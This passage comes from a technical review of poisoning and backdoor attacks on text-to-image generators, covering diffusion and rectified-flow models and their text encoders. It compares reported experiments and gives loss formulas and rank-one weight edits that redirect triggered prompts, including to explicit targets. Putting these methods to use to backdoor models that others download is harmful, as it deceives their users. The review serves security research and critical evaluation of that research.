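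The derivation also treats each caption separately, but in a real network related captions affect one another, which can change the result considerably. In the model that Shan and colleagues trained from scratch, 500 mismatched pairs made up only about 18 per cent of the examples related to a concept, yet the attack succeeded 77 per cent of the time.

Rectified flow is most likely to make a difference through how it weights time steps. By the formula above, the flow loss weights the same noise error 100 times as heavily as the noise loss does at t = 0.9, but only 1.2 times as heavily at t = 0.1. The noisiest steps, where t is near 1, largely determine a picture's layout and main subject. Rectified flow might therefore learn a swapped subject sooner, even though the final optimum is the same. This is a conjecture, and the comparison assumes that both losses use the straight path and draw t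 in the same way.

Rectified-flow models usually don't draw their training time steps uniformly. Esser and colleagues found that the velocity is hardest to predict in the middle of the path, so they trained on middle steps more often. The best-ranked of their 61 formulations draws 73 per cent of its time steps from between t = 0.25 and t = 0.75, compared with 50 per cent for a uniform draw. In the one-number example, much of the change in w happens in that range. Extra training there could help the network separate poisoned from clean pictures, but it would also help with the clean ones.

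Classifier-free guidance changes the sampling, not the training. At each step the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

v_guided = v(x, t, empty) + s·[v(x, t, c) − v(x, t, empty)]

When s = 1, the formula gives the ordinary prediction. Users normally choose a higher value because it makes the pictures follow the prompt more closely. The same formula works for noise predictions.

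Guidance can raise or lower the proportion of poisoned pictures. It roughly multiplies the frequency of each kind of picture by P(c | picture)^(s−1), where P(c | picture) is the probability that such a picture has the caption c in the training data. In the 10 per cent example with s = 2, if the 100 mismatched pictures show cats and another 900 cat pictures have correct captions, only a tenth of the cat pictures have the dog caption. The 100 then count as 10 against 900 dogs, and the proportion falls to about 1 per cent. If pictures like the mismatched ones never appear under another caption, the proportion stays at 10 per cent. If half of the dog pictures also have other captions, it rises to about 18 per cent.

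This is only an approximation, because guided sampling does not exactly follow the reweighted distribution. But it suggests that tests with harmless targets can be misleading. Cats are common in any large dataset, whereas developers often filter out explicit pictures. An explicit picture under a harmless caption may then be one of very few explicit pictures in the data, so guidance would do little to suppress it.

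### How close a noise-prediction model comes

Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, ran a data-only experiment that can be compared with the calculated share. The paper is the source of BiBadDiff, the data-only attack in Lin and colleagues' benchmark. They fine-tuned the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the ordinary noise loss and left the text encoder frozen. From a dataset of labelled photographs, they took 5 or 10 per cent of the pictures outside one target class, added a small black and white square to each, and gave them the target's caption, for example "A photo of a garbage truck". They then generated 1,000 pictures from that caption with a guidance weight of 5, and used trained classifiers to check each picture's subject and look for the square.

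Here, the square works as a label that shows where a feature of the output came from. Pan and colleagues call it a trigger, but it doesn't activate anything.

| Dataset and percentage of other classes poisoned | Calculated poisoned share of the target caption | Wrong subject, with square | Right subject, with square |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, 5% | about 31% | 33.8% | 16.4% |
| ImageNette, 10% | about 47% | 54.0% | 19.4% |
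| Caltech15, 5% | 41% | 52.8% | 37.6% |
| Caltech15, 10% | 58% | 69.6% | 24.4% |

The shares for Caltech15 follow from its 15 classes of 200 pictures each. The shares for ImageNette are based on the assumption that its ten classes are equal in size.

Wrong subjects appear at a rate fairly close to the ideal on ImageNette and 11 or 12 percentage points above it on Caltech15. The calculation fails more clearly in the last column. No training picture of a garbage truck had the square, so a perfect model would never draw a garbage truck with the square. The real model did so in up to a fifth of its pictures, because it had learned the square and the subject as separate features that could go with the same caption.

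When 1 per cent of the other pictures were poisoned, few outputs showed the wrong subject, and most of the squares appeared on outputs with the correct subject. The response to poison may therefore be steeper than the ideal straight line, weak when the poisoned share is low and too strong when it is high. When Pan and colleagues used matched pairs instead, no outputs showed the wrong subject, but the square still appeared more often than in the training data.

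Several of the omitted factors had measurable effects. A higher guidance weight produced more pictures with the square, though it mattered less than the amount of poison. At the lower dose, poisoning duplicated training images raised the rate of wrong subjects on ImageNette from 33.8 to 37.8 per cent. In a separate model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny labelled images, a sampler that added more randomness produced fewer wrong subjects with the square. If sampling were exact, the amount of added randomness would not change the distribution of pictures.

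### Image perturbations under different objectives

*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compares poisons across training objectives, including rectified flow. Textual inversion teaches a generator a new object from a few photographs by training a single new text vector for a made-up word and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The study's poisons are faint pixel changes designed to stop the model from learning the object, as an artist might want. They contain no explicit content, and they succeed when the model fails to copy the object, rather than when it produces a picture the attacker chose.

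The test set had five photographs of each of ten objects. Styborski and colleagues made six versions of the poison with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured how closely the generated objects resembled the clean photographs, using features from the image-recognition model DINOv2. A higher score means the model learned the object better, so a low score on poisoned data means the poison worked. The table gives the average score over all six poisons and the separate scores for two of them. The loss-raising poison changes the photograph to make the noise-prediction error as large as possible, while the encoder poison changes it so that the autoencoder compresses it into something close to an unrelated image.

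| Model and objective | Clean photographs | Average of six poisons | Loss-raising poison | Encoder poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, noise prediction | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, rectified flow | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, noise prediction | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, velocity prediction | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

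In version 1.5, the poisons removed about 60 per cent of the similarity under either objective, so rectified flow gave no protection. But the comparison is weak, because the rectified-flow model was already poor at learning objects from clean photographs. Styborski and colleagues suspect the cause is reflow, which its developers used to train it. In reflow, a model trains on pairs of starting noise and the picture that an existing model makes from that noise, which may fix the paths too rigidly for new concepts. Stable Diffusion 3 was trained on real images with independently drawn noise, as the derivation above assumes. The first row also had 5,000 training steps, twice as many as the other three.

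The two versions of Stable Diffusion 2.1 differ more. Velocity prediction reduced the average damage from about 60 to about 30 per cent, and the loss-raising poison became almost harmless. The encoder poison, which doesn't depend on the denoiser's objective, worked as well as before. One possible explanation is that a perturbation tuned to one loss works less well under another, but this doesn't fit neatly with the rectified-flow result, where the loss-raising poison worked very well. The "velocity" in version 2.1 is also a different mixture of noise and image from the one in rectified flow, because it uses the older curved path, and the two versions have separately trained weights. Stable Diffusion XL resisted nearly all the poisons, scoring 0.33 on average against 0.35 for clean photographs, and Styborski and colleagues are not sure why.

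The study gives better evidence on time steps. Near pure noise, a network trained to predict noise can almost return its input as the answer, so its error is close to zero and it learns little. Styborski and colleagues found that the perturbations act mainly at the less noisy steps. When they trained only on the noisiest 40 per cent of steps, the score for the loss-raising poison rose from 0.10 to 0.21 in the ordinary version 1.5. In the rectified-flow version it rose from 0.03 to 0.18, nearly the score for clean photographs.

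A defender cannot expect training only on noisy steps to protect against false captions, because a mismatched picture of a cat still shows a cat at every noise level and the model would still learn its overall shape. The result does show that a poison's effect can depend heavily on which steps training emphasises, and rectified flow changes that emphasis.

### Triggers in the starting noise

*TrojFlow* (Qi and Xu, 2024) successfully attacked rectified flow directly, but the attack uses no captions. Qi and Xu trained small generators on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces, then fine-tuned them with a second set of paths. The fine-tuned generators still turned ordinary noise into ordinary pictures, but produced the attacker's target when the noise contained a trigger, either a faint cartoon image or a white patch in one corner.

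On CIFAR-10, where the target was any picture of a horse, the cartoon trigger worked in 94.1 per cent of cases and the patch in 91.6 per cent. The classifier that judged the outputs recognised 99.1 per cent of real horses. Ordinary pictures became slightly worse, with the Fréchet Inception Distance rising from 4.19 to 4.66 for the cartoon trigger and 4.54 for the patch. For CelebA, Qi and Xu show sample pictures but give no measurements.

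They argue that flow models are especially easy to attack in this way. Rectified flow can connect any two distributions with straight lines, so the attacker only has to replace ordinary noise with triggered noise at one end. Earlier attacks on diffusion models needed a specially designed noising process. The cartoon attack reached 93.9 per cent after 30,000 steps of fine-tuning, whereas TrojDiff, a comparable attack on a diffusion model, reached 85.9 per cent after 50,000. The TrojDiff figure comes from its own paper, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap.

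TrojFlow's result is weak evidence about poisoned captions. In the derivation for poisoned captions, w equals p at the start because clean and poisoned examples draw their starting noise from the same distribution. TrojFlow uses a different noise distribution for poisoned examples, so the starting point already reveals which group a sample belongs to. The attacker must therefore control both the training code and the noise that the user's copy of the model starts from. *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also relies on control of the training, using an altered loss to plant a backdoor in robot controllers that use flow matching.

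None of these experiments trains the same denoiser on the same poisoned captions under both objectives. The comparison by Esser and colleagues would be a good template for such a test, because its 61 formulations shared an architecture, an optimiser and two datasets. Repeating a few of those runs with different fractions of one caption's training pictures poisoned would show whether the objective changes how often the model ends up producing poisoned pictures, or only how soon they appear.

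## Transformer denoisers and larger models

The calculation for a poisoned caption assumes only that the denoiser can represent the best prediction, so it gives the same result for a U-Net and a transformer. The architecture could still affect how quickly training approaches that result, and it directly affects attacks that edit particular components.

### Cross-attention and joint attention

Let C be the text vectors, with one row for each token, and X the image features, with one row for each position. A cross-attention layer in a U-Net computes

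Q = X·W_Q, K = C·W_K, V = C·W_V

where W_Q, W_K and W_V are matrices learned in training. Since C stays fixed during denoising, K and V are the same at every step and for every starting noise. Suppose an attacker changes W_V so that the text vector for "dog" gives the values that the vector for "cat" used to give. The layer then receives information about cats at every step of every picture made from that prompt.

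Joint attention, the method in Stable Diffusion 3, gives text tokens and image tokens their own queries, keys and values and stacks them:

Q = [C·W_Q,text ; X·W_Q,image]

K = [C·W_K,text ; X·W_K,image]

V = [C·W_V,text ; X·W_V,image]

The attention operation then has four parts, and three of them have a counterpart in the older generators.

| Part of joint attention | Counterpart in a U-Net generator |
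|---|---|
| image tokens draw on text tokens | cross-attention |
| image tokens draw on image tokens | self-attention, in separate layers |
| text tokens draw on text tokens | only inside the text encoder |
| text tokens draw on image tokens | none |

The text tokens attend to the image, so from the second block onwards the keys and values for "dog" depend on the unfinished picture, and therefore on the starting noise and the denoising step. In Esser and colleagues' design, the step number also rescales the text tokens before each attention operation, so even the first block's keys and values change with the step.

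### Attacks that depend on the U-Net

AttnBackdoor, one of two attacks in *Key-Value Mapping-Based Text-to-Image Diffusion Model Backdoor Attacks* (2026), tampers with the weights of Stable Diffusion. The attacker retrains only the W_K and W_V matrices in the cross-attention layers, about 5 per cent of the model's parameters, until the trigger produces one particular object, and then uploads the altered model. The reported success rate is 97.2 per cent.

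Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 have no such layers. The nearest equivalents are the text matrices in the blocks that keep separate weights for text and image. An attacker might well succeed by retraining those matrices on pictures of the target. But an edit calculated from the text vectors alone would be unreliable, because the text vectors that reach most blocks also depend on the picture. In the single-stream blocks of FLUX.1, where text and image share weights, changing the matrices would also change how the model processes every image token, so ordinary pictures would probably degrade more.

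*BadBlocks* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes another attack that depends on the U-Net's layout. The attack retrains parts of the blocks that expand the image grid back to full size, affecting 18 million of the model's 1,066 million parameters. The paper reports success rates of 99.95 per cent on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 99.82 per cent on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 99.97 per cent on Realistic Vision 4.0. Image quality barely changed in the first and third models, and the Fréchet Inception Distance of the second improved from 24.74 to 22.23. With a poisoning ratio below 10 per cent, the models still produced the target picture, but not in high resolution.

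All three of these generators have U-Nets. The "transformer blocks" that Pan, Chen and colleagues retrain are attention components inside the U-Net, so their results are not evidence about diffusion transformers. A diffusion transformer such as Stable Diffusion 3 keeps the same number of image tokens from its first block to its last, so it has no expanding stage to attack. Some other small group of its weights may be able to hold a backdoor, but finding it would take new experiments. The choice of weights made a large difference even in the U-Net, where retraining one type of layer alone failed and retraining too many blocks weakened the backdoor.

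Some defences depend on the layout too. T2IShield, a detector for backdoored prompts, averages the cross-attention maps of a U-Net and looks for a token that receives the attention normally given to the others. A defender could extract the corresponding part of a transformer's joint attention, but would have to work out again what a normal map looks like.

Planted data does not depend on this, because the victim's own training adjusts whatever weights the model has. The amount of poison a transformer needs can only be measured by experiment.

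### One attack on two U-Nets and FLUX.1

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, come closest to a direct comparison. They ran one attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4 (0.86 billion parameters), Stable Diffusion XL (3.5 billion) and FLUX.1 (12 billion). The attacker fine-tunes a public model on ten poisoned pairs and three clean ones, so 77 per cent of the data is poisoned, and every caption that contains the trigger belongs to a poisoned pair. The loss is essentially the ordinary one, so the attacker has little need to control the code but does choose the whole training set, as in the five-meme attack by Wu and colleagues.

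The trigger is an ordinary word that fits beside the subject of the prompt, so a user may type it by accident. The three clean pairs show the same subject without the trigger, so the model learns to produce the target only when the prompt contains the trigger.

Dai and colleagues also alter each target picture slightly before training to raise its CLIP score for matching its caption. The scores rise from 0.18–0.26 to 0.67–0.83, far above the 0.31–0.34 of genuine pairs. As a baseline, they repeat the attack with unaltered pictures that don't match their captions.

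The targets were a chessboard, a plain yellow square, and a composite of typical features of fruit, vehicles or mammals. An output counted as a success if its CLIP similarity to the target was higher than its similarity to the clean model's picture of the subject. The table shows totals for three subjects with ten images each.

| Target | Poisoned pictures | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion XL | FLUX.1 |
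|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | unaltered | 20 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Composite | altered | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Chessboard | unaltered | 9 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Chessboard | altered | 29 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Yellow square | unaltered | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Yellow square | altered | 19 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

A transformer denoiser does not prevent this attack. FLUX.1 learned the composites as well as the U-Nets did, even from unaltered pictures. The composites were probably the easiest targets, since they appear to show the same category as the prompt, such as fruit features for a fruit prompt. The abstract's claim of more than 90 per cent success with ten samples holds for the composites in all three models. For the chessboard, it holds only in Stable Diffusion 1.4 if "more than" is read strictly.

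FLUX.1 did worse on the chessboard, with 21 successes against 29 and 27. Its human ratings were also lower overall. Five people rated how unrelated each output was to its prompt, on a scale of up to five points. The average chessboard scores for the three subjects were 4.92, 3.52 and 3.00 in FLUX.1, compared with 4.92, 4.92 and 4.52 in Stable Diffusion XL. The ratings for Stable Diffusion 1.4 are less reliable because 17 of the 18 figures listed for its chessboard tests are identical to those for the composites in Stable Diffusion XL, which looks like a copying error.

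The gap does not establish that transformers resist poisoning. The three models also differ in size, text encoders and training objective. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned each model for the same amount, but more fine-tuning strengthened the attack in all three, so FLUX.1 may have needed more. The samples are also small, and seven successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 35 and 93 per cent.

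The figures were unstable when Dai and colleagues tested a possible defence, applying image transformations to the training pictures before fine-tuning in the hope of destroying the alterations. In FLUX.1, successes with the chessboard fell from 21 to 12 of 30, but those with the yellow square rose from 17 to 24. In Stable Diffusion XL the effects were reversed, with the chessboard rising from 27 to 30 and the yellow square falling from 16 to 6. No obvious difference between the architectures would explain this pattern, and chance is a simpler explanation for at least part of it.

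Images generated from 1,000 unrelated prompts kept most of their quality. Their Fréchet Inception Distance rose by almost the same amount in FLUX.1 (from 8.74 to 10.93) and Stable Diffusion XL (from 7.41 to 9.61). In Stable Diffusion 1.4 it fell slightly, from 26.40 to 24.32, which is an improvement.

FLUX.1 still produced the composites 90 to 100 per cent of the time when Dai and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, translated parts of the prompt into Spanish or introduced typing errors. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, they also found that words close in meaning to the trigger activated the backdoor more often than distant ones, while prompts without the trigger or a related word never did. Similarly, Zhai and colleagues obtained a kitten from a backdoor for dogs. T2IShield caught only two of the 60 prompts with a trigger (3.33 per cent) and wrongly flagged 7.38 per cent of the 2,940 clean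 prompts.

The results may not hold for newer models that don't use CLIP. Dai and colleagues chose CLIP because, they write, all modern text-to-image models use it. FLUX.1 does, but FLUX.2 reads prompts with a single vision-language model instead. The alterations might still help there, because they change the picture and not the encoder. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, random noise of similar strength also raised the number of successes for the chessboard from 9 to 25 out of 30, so a better match in CLIP cannot fully explain the results for that model. In FLUX.1, random noise produced only one success in 30.

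### Transformers that do not read prompts

In *BadRSSD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues attacked diffusion transformers that take no text and learn to represent images by removing noise from them. The trigger is a small grey box in the corner of the input image, which is meant to make the model output a fixed picture, such as a cartoon girl. The attacker trains the model with a loss that pulls triggered images towards that picture, both in the final pixels and in a compressed representation of the image.

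The main experiments used DiT-L/2, a diffusion transformer with 24 blocks, and poisoned 5 per cent of the data. The success rate ranged from 86.75 to 94.67 per cent across five combinations of datasets. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also ran two older attacks on the same transformer, BadDiffusion and TrojDiff, which put their triggers in the noise or image input. BadDiffusion succeeded in 71.02 per cent of cases and TrojDiff in 73.18 per cent. Increasing the poisoned share of the data from 5 to 50 per cent raised BadDiffusion's success rate to 92.65 per cent.

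The results for the two older attacks are probably more informative, because the new attack has a problem. The method computes the difference between the compressed representations of a triggered image and the target, then adds it to the triggered image's representation, which gives exactly the target's representation. The supplement to *BadRSSD* states that this adjustment also happens when the finished model processes a triggered image. Taken literally, this means the denoiser receives a noisy copy of the target and only has to clean it up, which even a model without a backdoor might do fairly well. An attacker would also need to control the software that prepares the user's images.

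The measure of success is also generous. An output counts if its structural similarity to the target, a score based on brightness, contrast and local patterns, exceeds a threshold. With 5 per cent poison, the reported success rates on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, are 86.75 and 91.26 per cent. The sample pictures show only partial success, so incomplete copies presumably pass the threshold.

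Wang, Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack on three other transformers to test whether it depends on the type used. DiT-XL/2 is a larger version with 28 blocks. U-ViT and Swin-UNet arrange transformer blocks in the shape of a U-Net, with an encoder, a decoder and shortcuts between them. According to the supplement to *BadRSSD*, adapting the attack mainly meant changing the image patch size and the layers from which one term of the loss takes its features.

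In all four networks, longer training reduced both the pixel error of the target picture and the Fréchet Inception Distance of clean outputs. DiT-XL/2 reached an error of 0.1127 and U-ViT 0.1179, a small difference that suggests the overall shape of the network matters little to this attack. However, the comparison cannot show whether transformers are easier or harder to attack than the denoisers in the older studies, because it includes neither success rates for the individual networks nor a conventional convolutional U-Net. It also does not test joint attention, because the models have no text tokens.

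### Are stronger models easier to poison?

Haonan Wang and colleagues, who introduced the SilentBadDiffusion attack in 2024, claimed that stronger diffusion models are easier to backdoor. If this held generally, a generator with 12 or 32 billion parameters would be at greater risk than Stable Diffusion 1.4.

SilentBadDiffusion is meant to make a model reproduce a copyrighted picture that its training data never contains in full. The attacker hides separate elements of the picture in otherwise ordinary images, with captions that mention those elements. Later, a prompt that combines the descriptions leads the model to reassemble the elements. The attacker only plants data, and the captions are broadly true, so the examples are close to matched pairs. A plausible reason for the claim about stronger models is that the attack depends on memorizing details and combining things learned separately,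 and stronger models tend to do both better.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, retested the attack on Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.5. They generated 100 images from each poisoned model and counted those that a copy-detection network scored above 0.5 for similarity to the protected picture. The table gives the average percentage of such images over ten attacks.

| Dataset | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 15% poisoned |
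|---|---|---|---|
| Pokemon | 6.60 | 14.55 | 16.15 |
| Style | 11.57 | 16.66 | 16.78 |
| Midjourney | 20.75 | 29.83 | 36.48 |
| DiffusionDB | 23.78 | 34.2 | 51.20 |

With 5 per cent poison, the rate for DiffusionDB is 3.6 times the rate for Pokemon. Results also vary within a dataset. In a separate test on Midjourney pictures with 10.55 per cent poison, Yang and colleagues got a rate of 15.35 per cent, about half the table's figure for nearly the same ratio. In the same test, hiding several elements in each poisoned picture raised the rate to 84.33 per cent. With six poisoned pictures among 500 clean ones, the original attack failed completely.

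An effect of model strength would be hard to detect against so much variation unless the comparison used the same protected pictures, the same clean data and many repetitions. These versions of Stable Diffusion are also a poor test of size, because they share one U-Net design and one text encoder and differ in their training. Yang and colleagues used FLUX.1 only to make the pictures in the Style dataset.

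Results from other attacks don't support a simple rule about model size either. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, success with the chessboard fell as the models grew, success with the yellow square showed no trend, and the composites worked on every model. Shan and colleagues needed more poison for pretrained models than for one trained from scratch on a smaller dataset. Greater size could plausibly make poisoning easier or harder. A larger denoiser may learn a rare association from fewer examples, but its developers have usually trained it on more clean pictures, which the poison has to overcome. None of these experiments varied model size while keeping earlier training the same.

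### Explicit pictures

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the explicit-content experiment on Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX or a later image generator and published the results. Dai and colleagues name sexually explicit and violent pictures as possible targets, but they tested only harmless ones on FLUX.1.

Their results give some reason to expect that explicit targets would work, because an explicit photograph is full of detail, like the composites that FLUX.1 learned from ten examples. But Dai and colleagues suggest that detailed targets are easier to learn because the original training data probably contained similar features. Removing explicit pictures from that data also removes some of those features, so the attack might need more examples or more fine-tuning. In their one test of sexual content on Stable Diffusion 2, Wu and colleagues' attack worked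 despite such filtering.

This expectation applies to an attacker who chooses the fine-tuning set. Planting a few explicit pictures among a company's many clean ones is harder, and the FLUX.1 experiments do not test it, even with a chessboard. Ten of their 13 pairs were poisoned, so they do not show how a text-to-image transformer responds when most of its training examples are clean.

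## Several text encoders and larger text encoders

Developers normally keep the text encoders frozen while they train the denoiser, so poisoned image-caption pairs don't change the encoders. This is true of a single small CLIP model and of the three encoders in Stable Diffusion 3, which have 5.6 billion parameters in total.

An attacker can still tamper with an encoder's weights and offer the file for download. Most experiments on generators with several encoders test this kind of attack. It is realistic because many people download encoders separately. *TWIST* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the three most popular text encoders on the model-sharing site Civitai had 114,700, 64,000 and 18,200 downloads.

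The two kinds of attack overlap when someone trains the encoder along with the denoiser, as some people do to improve picture quality. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) repeated the Nightshade attack with 100 mismatched pairs and found that the encoder's text vectors had changed. A frozen encoder's vectors cannot change, so they must have trained the encoder too.

### How an altered encoder redirects a prompt

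The standard method comes from Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, who attacked the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They start with two copies of the encoder. One copy, E, stays fixed as a reference, and they train the other, Ẽ, with two loss terms:

L_utility = average of d(E(w), Ẽ(w)) over ordinary prompts w

L_backdoor = average of d(E(y), Ẽ(v + trigger)) over prompts v with the trigger inserted

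Here d measures how far apart two text vectors are, and y is the prompt the attacker secretly wants the generator to follow. The total loss is L_utility plus a weighted L_backdoor. The utility term keeps the altered encoder's output for ordinary prompts close to the clean encoder's. The backdoor term makes the altered encoder turn a prompt with the trigger into the vectors the clean encoder produces for y.

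Suppose y is "a cat on a table" and a user types "a boat on a lake" with the trigger in it. The denoiser receives only the text encoder's output, which is roughly the vectors for "a cat on a table", so it draws that scene. The attacker can keep y fixed, which replaces the whole scene, or derive y from each prompt by changing one attribute, such as making the same scene black and white.

This training uses English captions but no pictures, and it doesn't involve the denoiser. Planting one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single graphics processor. Struppek and colleagues also put 32 backdoors into one encoder, and these still worked in their sample pictures. They then moved that encoder, unchanged, into an image-search system, where the triggers brought up pictures that matched the attacker's hidden descriptions. The backdoor therefore doesn't depend on a U-Net or a particular training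 objective, and any system that relies on the encoder can inherit it.

A corrupted text encoder can only redirect a prompt to pictures the generator can already make. Struppek and colleagues point out that a backdoor fails if the developers' filtering has left the generator unable to produce the target. Fine-tuning on poisoned pairs can teach the denoiser new pictures, as when Wu and colleagues obtained nudes from Stable Diffusion 2 despite its filtered training data. Removing explicit pictures from the original data should therefore protect better against a corrupted encoder than against an attacker who fine-tunes the denoiser.

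Some attempts also failed in part, leaving traces of the original scene, and some prompts needed more than one trigger character. Struppek and colleagues considered a single success rate unsuitable for such results and measured similarities instead, so their figures cannot be compared directly with the percentages in later papers. They tested only CLIP but "confidently expect" other encoders to be vulnerable too.

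### Altering one, two or three encoders in Stable Diffusion 3

Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Just Enough*, tested the method on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which has three text encoders: CLIP-L (about 123 million parameters), CLIP-G (695 million) and T5-XXL (nearly 4.8 billion). They altered each encoder separately with the same two loss terms, then generated pictures with all seven possible combinations of altered and clean encoders.

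The attack had four types of target: replacing the whole scene, swapping a dog for another object, changing the style, and changing what a person is doing to an animal. The table gives the smallest set of encoders an attacker could alter and still do about as well as by altering all three. "Adapters" refers to a version of the attack that needs fewer computing resources.

| Target | Encoders altered | Success, full retraining | Success, adapters | Parameters in the adapters |
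|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scene | all three | 97.8% | 99% | 11.40 million |
| Object | CLIP-G | 100% | 99% | 6.32 million |
| Style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 99.6% | 100% | 8.06 million |
| Action | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% | 77% | 8.06 million |

When the target was the whole scene, altering only the two CLIP encoders still succeeded 70 per cent of the time, and altering pairs that included T5 also worked well. Extra encoders therefore weakened this attack but did not stop it. For the other three targets, the attack could succeed without altering T5, even though T5 holds 85 per cent of the encoder parameters.

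The way Stable Diffusion 3 uses its encoders may explain these results. The two CLIP models supply the summary vector and half of the text positions, and T5 supplies the other half. When only the CLIP models are corrupted, the T5 positions still describe the requested scene, which makes it hard to replace the whole scene. A new style or object contradicts much less of that description. CLIP-G also supplies 1,280 of the summary vector's 2,048 numbers, which may be why corrupting it alone could replace the dog. Chen and colleagues did not test these explanations.

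They attribute the lower success with actions to the denoiser, which also influences how figures interact in a picture. Their CLIP scores support a version of this. Pictures from the attacked models scored between 22.97 and 23.19 for similarity to the target action, compared with 23.18 for the clean model. If the clean model's score comes from asking for the target action directly, as its size suggests, the attack worked about as well as it could. The remaining failures would then come from the judge or from the generator, which does not always draw a requested action clearly.

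A question-answering model scored scenes and actions, while classifiers trained for the purpose scored objects and styles, so the success rates in different rows of the table are not strictly comparable. The tests for scenes and styles used only 50 captions.

The adapters are a standard way to fine-tune a large network cheaply. The attacker leaves a weight matrix W of n by m numbers frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, B of n by r and A of r by m:

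W' = W + B·A

Only the matrices B and A need training. With n and m at 1,000 and r at 10, they contain 20,000 numbers instead of a million. In Stable Diffusion 3, the adapters were 0.11 to 0.20 per cent of the size of the three encoders, measured in parameters, and they matched full retraining for every target. The quality of ordinary pictures hardly changed, with a Fréchet Inception Distance of 24.46 for the clean model and between 24.29 and 25.01 with the adapters. The growing size of text encoders therefore does little to prevent tampering.

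In an appendix, Chen and colleagues repeated the adapter attack with one scene, one object and one style as targets. Success rates were 97 to 100 per cent on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 94 to 100 per cent on Stable Diffusion XL. They did not test FLUX, and none of their targets was sexually explicit.

### Editing a single layer of CLIP or T5

Li and colleagues avoid training data altogether. Their attack, TWIST, changes one weight matrix in the middle of the encoder:

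W' = W + u·vᵀ

For an input x, the output of that layer becomes W·x + (v·x)·u. The attacker chooses v so that v·x is large when the prompt contains the trigger and close to zero otherwise. A short optimisation then finds the direction u that moves the encoder's final output towards the target's text vectors, with a penalty that keeps the change small. The edit took 25 seconds and changed 2.36 million parameters.

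TWIST's average success rate was 91 per cent over four object swaps on Stable Diffusion 1.5, ranging from 84.6 to 97.2 per cent. The abstract calls this a 78 per cent improvement on the best method from 2024, EvilEdit, which edits the U-Net's cross-attention matrices and averaged 12.75 per cent in this test. The older encoder attack by Struppek and colleagues averaged 90.35 per cent, so TWIST improves on it mainly by being faster and easier to carry out.

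Li and colleagues tried only one swap, from dog to cat, on other generators. It succeeded in 100 per cent of cases on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 98 per cent on versions 2.1 and XL, and 95 per cent on FLUX.1, where they edited only T5. In Stable Diffusion 3, editing CLIP-G alone could replace a dog, but FLUX.1 uses its encoders differently. Its CLIP encoder supplies only a summary of the prompt, while T5 supplies the whole token-by-token sequence, so an attacker who wants to change one object has good reason to choose T5.

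The edit also affected ordinary pictures more in FLUX.1. Their Fréchet Inception Distance rose from 29.48 to 32.75, whereas it rose by at most 1.14 in the Stable Diffusion models. Li and colleagues acknowledge a moderate loss of quality.

Small differences between these success rates mean little. For the same dog-to-cat swap on Stable Diffusion 1.5, TWIST scores 93 per cent in one of the paper's tables and 100 per cent in another. Results for rival attacks vary much more between papers. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, EvilEdit scored between 0 and 2.2 per cent for this swap in Li and colleagues' tests, but 100 per cent for an object swap in Chen and colleagues' tests. The method by Struppek and colleagues scored 0 per cent on Stable Diffusion 2.1 in tests by Li and colleagues, who offer no explanation. Version 2.1 has a different CLIP encoder from 1.5, so the method may need adjustment for each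 encoder, or this attempt may have gone wrong.

Fine-tuning elsewhere in the generator did not reliably remove the backdoor. Li and colleagues combined their altered encoder with ten adapters downloaded from Civitai. The attack still succeeded 88 per cent of the time on average with the five adapters unrelated to dogs, and 64 per cent with the five related to dogs, though individual results in the dog-related group ranged from 0 to 97.4 per cent.

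Two studies provide some evidence about explicit targets. Li and colleagues made an everyday adjective trigger nudity, and published a few masked sample images but no success rate. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) used nudity and violence as targets in Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, but its attack tampered with the encoders' code and poisoned no data.

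### Damage to prompts without a trigger

A backdoored encoder can also mishandle prompts that contain no trigger. Chen and Zhu used the method of Struppek and colleagues to give Stable Diffusion 1.4 a backdoor that makes pictures black and white. When a prompt without the trigger asked for a black-and-white photograph, the model sometimes produced a colour picture.

They measured how far each prompt's text vector had moved:

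drift(x) = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_backdoored(x))

where f_clean(x) and f_backdoored(x) are the vectors from the original and altered encoders. They compared 120 prompts that asked for a black-and-white picture in various words, such as "grayscale photo", with 120 neutral ones. None contained the trigger. The average drift was 9.43 times as large for the black-and-white prompts. For a backdoor that makes pictures blurry, prompts that asked for blur drifted 3.17 times as far as neutral ones, and for a backdoor that adds a dog, the ratio was only 1.50.

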